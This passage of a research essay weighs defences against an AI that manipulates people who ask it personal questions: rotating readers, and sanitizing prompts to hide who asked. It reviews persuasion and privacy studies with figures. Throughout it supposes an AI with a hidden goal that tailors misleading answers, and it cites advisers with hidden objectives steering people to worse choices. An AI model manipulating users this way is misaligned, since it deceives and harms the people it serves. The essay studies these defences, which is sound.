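On average, a message written for somebody else had about two thirds of the effect of a correctly tailored one, though that difference could have been due to chance. The mismatched message lost most of its effect when the topic was NATO, but none when it was digital privacy. Overall, the generic message did at least as well as the correctly tailored one, so a manipulator here would have had no reason to tailor messages, and rotating the readers would not have hindered them. Giving GPT-4 nine facts about a reader instead of one didn't increase the effect either.

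The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 people talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. In others, they had trained the system on such opinions along with nine demographic and political details. Personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no personalisation method added more than one point. The model achieved 8.34 points when told only to be as persuasive as it could, and telling it to use facts and evidence added 2.29.

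Tailoring therefore added about a twentieth to the basic effect. If it raised the answerer's success at the hospital in the same proportion, from 15% without tailoring to about 16% with it, rotating readers would hardly be worth the trouble.

Experiments published in 2026 are less uniform. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) came closest to testing rotation by measuring behaviour rather than opinions. GPT-4.5 and human writers wrote three versions of appeals for cancer charities. One suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, one was generic, and one suited a person with the opposite traits. Readers could donate some or all of a ten-cent bonus.

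In the first study, with 658 people, personalised appeals raised no more than generic ones, and mismatched appeals raised less. In the second, with 642 people, personalised appeals received 13.7% of the bonus on average, generic ones 11.1% and mismatched ones 11.0%. Changing the reader would have eliminated this gain from tailoring. But the stakes were tiny, and the mismatches were greater than rotation would produce, because a reader drawn at random would share some of the intended reader's traits.

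In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 813 people in China discuss genetically modified food with a chatbot. A chatbot given only their demographics, or only how risky they thought the food was, was no more persuasive than a generic version. One given both was more persuasive, mainly with people who already had a favourable view of the risks.

In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues ran advertisements on Meta's platforms in the UK, tailored to men, women, younger adults or older adults. The tailored versions didn't attract significantly more engagement than a general one, and some attracted less. Meta's software selected who saw each advertisement, so the test of the wording wasn't properly randomised.

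None of these experiments tested rotation, and it is unclear whether anyone has. A direct test would give one person's question to an AI with a hidden goal, then compare the answer's effect on that person with its effect on a randomly chosen reader. The test would also need a generic answer as a baseline.

### Why the experiments disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compare tailoring with different things. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* found that, in 16 of 18 comparisons, people with more of a personality trait had a clearly stronger preference for messages written to suit it than people with less. This shows that readers differ, but not that a message aimed at one reader beats a good message for everybody. In 13 of the 18 comparisons, readers as a whole also leaned towards one version.

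The facts available to the persuader matter too. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument for a policy may be the same for most people. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what different groups believe, or reduced each group to one typical opinion. A better model could avoid those mistakes. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), they agree that their result doesn't show that personalisation is ineffective, and they expect future experiments to find some advantage.

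Results also vary by issue. *Tailored Truths* (2025) cites a study by Tappin and others in which targeting messages by a few demographic traits was 70% more effective than sending everyone the single best message. According to Hackenburg and Margetts, that advantage appeared on some issues and not others. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one on controversial American issues.

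Small samples make this harder to settle. Salvi and colleagues had about 150 people debate each version of GPT-4. That sample was large enough to detect a large benefit from tailoring, but not one as small as 0.43 points.

### From political opinions to private decisions

The political experiments show that an AI can be very persuasive without a profile of the reader. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did, even after the debaters had practised against the AI. The researchers also divided the audience by demographics, politics and psychology into 49 overlapping groups, and the AI's advantage over human persuaders was statistically clear in 45 of them. Replacing one reader with another would do little against an AI that is so persuasive across different groups.

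These experiments are a weaker guide to what a manipulator could do with a personal question. Someone's money troubles matter little in an argument about NATO but a lot in deciding whether to take a refund. The AI also had to argue for a position the researchers had set, while a manipulator could choose a goal to suit the person's weakness. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which advisers running on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from tailoring, but it suggests that private choices may be easier to influence than political opinions.

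Getting people to act is also different from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a short conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so tailoring could matter more or less for actions than for opinions.

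In the same studies, the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the petition. This suggests that a manipulator could also use profiles to choose readers who are already inclined to do what it wants, even if it says the same thing to everyone. Drawing the reader at random prevents the manipulator from making that choice.

Persuasion is also weaker when the subject seldom comes up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot that covertly promoted a universal basic income to some of them. The covert promotion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers attribute the small effect to how rarely conversations suited to persuasion arise naturally. This is less reassuring for someone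 who asks an AI about a decision, since they have already raised the subject.

### Readers who are too alike

Rotation requires readers with different weaknesses, but people who work together may share the same ones. If the hospital blames all its engineers for breakdowns, an answer written to mislead the worried engineer might mislead the others 25% of the time instead of 5%. With 20 possible readers, it would then mislead whoever reads it about 25% of the time, almost as often as if the asker had read it.

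A majority vote also helps less when the readers are similar. The 6% figure for three readers assumed that each was misled independently. If instead 15% of misleading answers fooled every engineer and the rest fooled none, the majority would be wrong 15% of the time, as often as a single reader. Engineers who have the same training and check the answer in the same manual could be close to this case, so adding a nurse or an accountant might help more than adding ten more engineers.

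### An answerer that learns the pool

If the same 20 people keep reading the answers, the answerer can tailor its answers to the group. An answer that works 30% of the time on people with a certain weakness and 5% of the time on others does better than the generic answer once more than eight of the 20 have that weakness. The answerer might learn this from the readers' follow-up questions, or from their own questions if they take turns asking.

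An AI could also learn which answers persuade readers without knowing anything about them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. The persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the second model picked one. This added 2.32 points to the persuasiveness of open models, more than five times what personalisation added. It added only about 0.63 points for models that AI companies had already trained extensively.

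The hospital could withhold its decisions from the answerer, reset it between questions and regularly replace some of the readers. Replacing readers regularly could also keep them from growing attached to the AI. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. How close they felt to it and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. The study didn't test whether closeness made people easier to manipulate.

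### When the asker sees the answer anyway

Most people who ask an AI something personal want to read the reply themselves, but if the random reader forwards it to them, the tailored message still reaches its target. A note saying that the answer may be tailored isn't enough to fix this. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues tested pop-up warnings on political advertisements matched to people's personalities and found that the warnings did not eliminate the advertisements' persuasive advantage (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, 2025).

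A summary in the reader's own words is safer. If an answer played on the shame of the woman with the secret gambling debt, a stranger could read it and pass on only the practical advice about telling her husband. A summary might also weaken generic persuasion, which often depends on how much the AI writes. In the contest with champion debaters, the AI averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters who had practised against it.

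If the AI's answer misleads the reader, the reader will write a misleading summary in good faith. The asker may trust the summary more because a person wrote it, and can't check it without reading the original answer, which the reader was supposed to keep from them.

### What rotation costs

A randomly chosen reader often lacks the context to use the answer well. An engineer from another department may not know that one ward's ventilators have an unusual power supply, and could approve advice that the asker would have rejected at once. Briefing the reader helps, but if the asker writes the briefing, it may pass on the asker's fears as well as the facts.

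Rotation also takes time. If the hospital sends 100 questions a day and three people each spend ten minutes on every answer, that is 50 hours of work a day. Follow-up questions take longer because each new reader has to catch up on the conversation.

The loss of privacy may be the hardest drawback to accept. With rotation, the AI still receives everything the asker wrote, and other people see much of it too, because a reader can't judge an answer without knowing the question. Someone hiding a gambling debt might reasonably fear a colleague more than an AI company. Using outside readers would be less awkward for the asker, but they would have even less context.

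Rotation therefore suits an organisation's decisions better than a private person's problems. A committee can choose among several qualified readers and wait a day for their opinions. The relative in Hawick could ask a randomly chosen pharmacist to read the AI's advice about warfarin, but that pharmacist could probably answer the question without the AI.

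## What hiding the asker costs in useful answers

Changing the question avoids the drawbacks of rotating the readers, but it can make the answer worse, because the advice may depend on details that also point to the asker.

### Similar text, different answer

Researchers use "utility" for two things. Text utility is how close the sanitized question stays to the original, which a program can score by counting shared words. Answer utility is how good the final reply is. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* measures it by comparing the reply the asker gets with the one the original question would have produced. The asker cares about the reply, but many scores in anonymization research measure the text. GRASP's loss of more than half the meaning, for example, is not a direct measure of answer quality.

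A sanitized question can score well on text utility and badly on answer utility. Suppose a sanitizer treats medicine names as private and changes "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" to "Can I take ibuprofen with paracetamol?" Only one of the six words changes, but the right answer goes from no, because of the risk of serious bleeding, to yes for most adults.

The reverse also happens. Somebody might write:

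> Mum's 70th on saturday and muggins here is doing scones for 40!! recipe does 12 and takes 350g flour, how much do i need

The sanitizer could send "What is 350 × 40 ÷ 12?" This removes almost all of the original text, but the answer, about 1,170 grams, is just as good.

Published scores for word overlap and readability diverge in the same way. In tests by Shen and colleagues, Reddit-style posts masked by Microsoft's Azure tool scored 0.957 out of 1 for word overlap with the originals but 0.371 for readability. Posts reworded by the paraphrasing model Dipper scored 0.676 for overlap, 0.970 for readability and 0.937 for meaning.

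*BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) came closer to measuring answers. It gave an AI agent 200 tasks that ended in an action, such as sending a message, and a judge model rated each action's helpfulness from 0 to 3. The average without protection was 2.42. One sanitizer replaced private details with invented ones and kept 91% of the other text, but helpfulness fell to 1.69 because the agent acted on the invented details. Another replaced them with labelled placeholders, such as a tag meaning "person 1", and scored 2.21 even though it kept only 75% of the other text.

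### Needed, helpful and irrelevant details

What matters is the role that each detail plays in the answer. An answer needs a detail if the correct advice would change without it. A detail is helpful if it makes the advice more specific or easier to follow, and irrelevant if it does neither. Take this message:

> Hi, I'm Priya Nair, a baker in Ludlow. I'm 34 and 30 weeks pregnant, and my back is killing me after my shift. Can I take ibuprofen?

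Doctors advise against ibuprofen this late in pregnancy because it can harm the baby's kidneys and circulation. The table shows what happens as a sanitizer removes one detail after another.

| Detail removed | Correct advice for the question that remains |
|---|---|
| Name | Avoid ibuprofen, consider paracetamol, and call the midwife if the pain comes and goes |
| Town | The same, but the AI can't name the nearest maternity unit |
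| Occupation | The same, but the AI can't suggest less lifting and standing at work |
| Age | The same |
| Pregnancy | Most adults can take ibuprofen for a few days, with food |

The first four removals make the answer somewhat less convenient for Priya. The last reverses the advice and removes the warning about pain that comes and goes, which can be a sign of early labour.

Her age doesn't affect the answer here, but only because her pregnancy already implies that she is neither a child nor elderly. If the sanitizer had removed the mention of her pregnancy first, her age would have mattered, since children need smaller doses and older people are more likely to bleed. A sanitizer therefore can't judge each detail separately.

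A detail the AI needs to give a useful answer can also reveal a lot about who is asking. Roughly 1 in 150 people in Britain is pregnant at any time, so mentioning a pregnancy is enough to give away about seven bits of identifying information.

### How little a typical prompt needs

Most personal details in ordinary prompts seem to be more like Priya's name than her pregnancy. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* tested this on 315 messages from two public collections of chats, each message with at least three kinds of personal detail. A program could delete each detail, make it vaguer or keep it. It started with the most heavily redacted version of a message and restored details until the reply was good enough. To check each reply, the program put the hidden details back into it, and a judge model compared it with the reply to the original message.

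When GPT-5 was answering, the program could delete 85.7% of the details and make another 8.6% vaguer, but had to keep the other 5.7% as they were. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model, it could delete only 19.3% and had to keep 69.7%. If this pattern holds for newer models, the models that are best at profiling people also need the fewest details to answer their questions.

The figures count only the details that a detector had marked, such as names, places and dates, so GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of those details, not 85.7% of everything people wrote. On medical and legal exam questions, GPT-5 could do without 97.1% of the marked details, but the researchers had kept only questions that all nine models answered correctly five times in a row. These questions may also have been in some models' training data.

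A sanitizer can't run this search on an AI that the asker distrusts, so it has to predict which details the answer needs. Language models asked to predict this directly usually disclosed more than the search had shown to be necessary, often by making a detail vaguer when they could have deleted it.

### When the AI doesn't know enough about the person

Advice that suits most people can harm someone with an unusual problem. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money. They had health and finance professionals invent clients who were more or less vulnerable, for example because of debt, isolation or chronic illness. A judge model scored each reply for safety from 1 to 7, once without seeing the client's profile and once with it.

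The replies averaged about 5, or "safe", when the judge had no client profile. Once the judge could see the client's circumstances, the same replies scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for the most vulnerable clients and 5 or 6 for the least vulnerable.

Next, the researchers added up to five facts about the client to each question. This raised the score for the most vulnerable clients from 3 to almost 4 and made little difference for the least vulnerable. Hiding those facts would therefore lower the score mainly for vulnerable people, who may also have the most to fear from manipulation and so the strongest reason to hide. No human experts checked the judge's scores, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

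People seem to know which facts matter. For each health topic, 100 regular AI users ranked the facts they would mention in a question, and on average 4.5 of their top five were also in the professionals' top five. A sanitizer that removes whatever people say about themselves would therefore remove much of what an adviser wants to know.

Many facts that matter to an answer never appear in the question. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied 5,657 real health conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A judge model scored ChatGPT's replies first on their own and then with a health profile drawn from the same user's earlier conversations. With the profile, about a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk became high-risk, while only 5.6 to 9.9% of those first rated high-risk became low-risk.

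The high-risk share rose most for fitness advice, by 26 to 30 percentage points. Fasting or heavy lifting is fine for most healthy adults but can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder or recent surgery. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* gives the example of Avery, an invented user who wants a marathon plan and can tolerate inaccurate answers because they check everything afterwards. But Avery might not think to check whether a diet plan is safe with an old stomach ulcer.

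These ratings overstate how much hiding the asker worsens answers, though. In the high-risk cases that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read, the user's ChatGPT history usually contained the information needed to avoid harm, but ChatGPT hadn't added a warning. Hiding an ulcer from an AI doesn't make the answer worse if the AI would have ignored the ulcer anyway. Hiding such facts will worsen answers more if AI models get better at using them.

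AI models can already use some details about the asker to give safer answers. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) tested eight models that answer questions about images, and giving them the user's background raised their average scores on all five measures of safety. Without it, they were fairly good at spotting a visible hazard but couldn't connect it to the user's particular vulnerabilities.

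Removing style, by contrast, can improve an answer. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) points out that models answer worse when a question contains typing errors. A sanitizer that corrects the spelling in a frightened person's message may therefore improve the answer as well as help hide who asked.

### Placeholders that the asker's machine fills in

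Placeholders work when the AI doesn't need to reason about the details they replace. It can draft a letter to "person 1" about "invoice 2", and a program on the asker's machine can insert the real name and number afterwards. But it can't decide whether "medicine 1" is safe with "medicine 2" without knowing which medicines they are.

*PromptGraph* tries to avoid hiding details that the task depends on. It gives each phrase i a privacy score Pᵢ, and each pair of related phrases a score Iᵢⱼ for how much one helps to reconstruct the other. It then looks for the set of phrases to hide that gives the highest value of

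Σ Pᵢ − 0.2 × Σ Iᵢⱼ,

where the first sum covers the hidden phrases and the second covers every pair with at least one phrase hidden. A moderately private phrase stays if hiding it would break too many useful links.

An attacker who saw the sanitized prompt and the raw reply recovered the exact hidden value about 5% of the time, and inferred its type or meaning about 35% of the time. The models that answered had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they got between 25% and 34% of medical exam questions right, little better than guessing among four options. The paper doesn't report how they did on unprotected questions, so it's unclear how much the protection affected their accuracy.

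Removing the Iᵢⱼ scores for links between phrases lowered the rate of inferred meanings from 35% to 24%, but it also cut one model's accuracy on the medical questions by about half, from 25% to 12%.

Privacy also depends on when a program restores the details. Ma and colleagues compared restoring them while the agent was still planning with waiting until its final action. Early restoration left 51.0% of the protected values readable in the text the agent worked from, and late restoration left 1.6%. Waiting did not measurably reduce helpfulness, which scored 2.26 with late restoration and 2.15 with early restoration.

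They also found that leakage is easy to mismeasure. Placeholders cut the share of exact identifiers in the agent's final action from 13.7% to about 3%, but hiding a name doesn't always hide the facts about a person. When a judge model and a human reader assessed whether those facts could still be inferred, they agreed barely more often than chance. The human reader could infer every fact from the unprotected texts and between 24% and 53% of them from the sanitized ones, depending on the method. Those percentages are rough because there were only 17 texts per method.

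### A local model that writes the request

Another approach is to have a small trusted model do part of the work. Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, built a system with three steps:

1. A model on the asker's machine reads the message and writes a new request without the personal details.
2. A stronger remote model answers the new request.
3. The local model reads that answer alongside the original message and writes the final reply.

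They tested it on 237 real chat requests, mostly about job applications, company finances and emails. A judge model decided whether each reply was at least as good as ChatGPT or GPT-4's original reply. They separately measured leakage as the share of listed personal items, such as names and companies, that were judged to appear in the request sent to the remote model. This measure didn't include style or implied traits.

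| Who answered | Replies at least as good (%) | Personal items sent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, original message | 88.2 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini, redacted message | 77.2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B at home, original message | 81.5 | 0 |
| PAPILLON, using both models | 85.5 | 7.5 |

People who only redacted their message before sending it would have got worse replies than people who used a small model on their own computer instead. PAPILLON did better than the small model alone, closing four points of the 6.7-point gap between that model and GPT-4o mini, but it revealed 7.5% of the personal items to the remote model.

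The four-point gain is modest, but these were everyday writing tasks that a small model can often manage. On a hard medical or legal question, today's strongest models should add far more than GPT-4o mini did. Sanitizing the question could then also reduce answer quality more. With GPT-4 Turbo as the remote model, direct answers scored 91.0 and PAPILLON's scored 87.4, a loss of 3.6 points instead of 2.7.

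The local model also has to be reasonably capable. With a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, only 58.0% of replies were good enough, and 39.3% of the personal items got through.

### Age bands, general rules and answers for every case

Some details that the AI needs can be made vaguer without harming the answer. In Britain, about 1 person in 100 is 67, so that age carries 6.6 bits of identifying information, while "65 or over" fits about 1 in 5 and carries 2.3. An age range works if the advice is the same for everyone in it. For a question about free flu vaccination, which starts at 65, "65 or over" is as good as the exact age, but "in my sixties" isn't, because it includes people under 65. The range should start and end where the advice changes, which the asker can find out by first asking a general question.

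Deleting a detail still hides it better than making it vaguer. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* had other models guess the original details. Depending on the set of questions, the models recovered 5.6% to 14.9% of the details that had been made vaguer and 2.7% to 7.7% of the deleted ones.

The asker can often avoid giving the detail by asking for the general rule. Priya could ask "Who should not take ibuprofen, and what can they take instead?" and find pregnancy listed in the answer. Her question reveals only that somebody is interested in ibuprofen, and it doesn't have to fit a ready-made template. But Priya has to recognise which entries apply to her. That is easy for pregnancy but much harder for a condition such as "reduced kidney function", which people can have without knowing it.

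Rules can also interact. For example, ibuprofen is harder on the kidneys when taken with both ACE inhibitors and diuretics, two common kinds of blood-pressure medicine, than with either alone. The asker could cover such combinations by requesting a separate answer for every case, but the number of cases grows quickly. At 50 words per case, five yes-or-no facts make 32 cases and 1,600 words, while ten make 1,024 cases and about 51,000 words. A trusted program at home could pick out the asker's case, but the AI would have to answer every case correctly.

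A manipulative AI can still exploit an answer that gives separate advice for different groups of people. If somebody asks what an airline customer should do at each level of income, the AI can put bad advice in the entry for people short of money. As with pooled questions, it can target a worry without knowing who has it. But the answer contains none of the asker's secrets, so they can show all of it to a pharmacist or a friend.

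Follow-up questions from the AI can undo the protection. *Enhancing the Medical Context-Awareness Ability of LLMs via Multifaceted Self-Refinement Learning* (2025) describes a method that checks whether a health question lacks context needed for a safe answer and has the model ask for it. Asking is good medical practice, but the replies can reveal the details that the sanitizer removed. A trusted model on the asker's machine could run the same check before the question is sent. If the check showed that Priya's question didn't mention pregnancy, she could say whether she is pregnant or ask for advice covering both cases.

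### Time, money and changes that nobody notices

Hiding the asker adds fairly little computing time and expense. *PromptGraph* took about 1.1 seconds to sanitize a prompt of 256 phrases, far less than the hours a pool can take to fill. PAPILLON raised the total bill for 237 requests from $0.063 to $0.076. Its requests were shorter than the originals, but the remote model's answers were longer, and output costs more than input. These figures exclude the cost of running the local model, which used a data-centre graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory.

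Mistakes by the sanitizer could do far more harm to an answer. One person in the PAPILLON test wanted help rewording an email telling a colleague that Uber would be the cheapest and quickest way to collect some equipment. The local model instead sent the remote model a question about how to ship sensitive electronics. It then used the answer to write an email recommending a specialist carrier such as FedEx or UPS, the opposite of what the sender had meant. The exchange still got a perfect privacy score because none of the personal items leaked.

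The sender would probably have noticed the change on reading the email. An error in a medical question is harder to catch, because the reply can be correct for the question the AI received. If a sanitizer removes the mention of Priya's pregnancy, she gets sensible, well-written advice about ibuprofen for somebody who isn't pregnant. The reply may not look wrong to her, and the AI can't warn her about the risks in pregnancy because that detail was missing from the question.

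The simplest safeguard is to show the asker the sanitized question before sending it. This suits Priya, who has only one sentence to check and would probably notice that it no longer says she is pregnant. But *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* describes another invented user, Sasha, who summarises confidential reports at work and would find a tool that needed constant supervision counterproductive.
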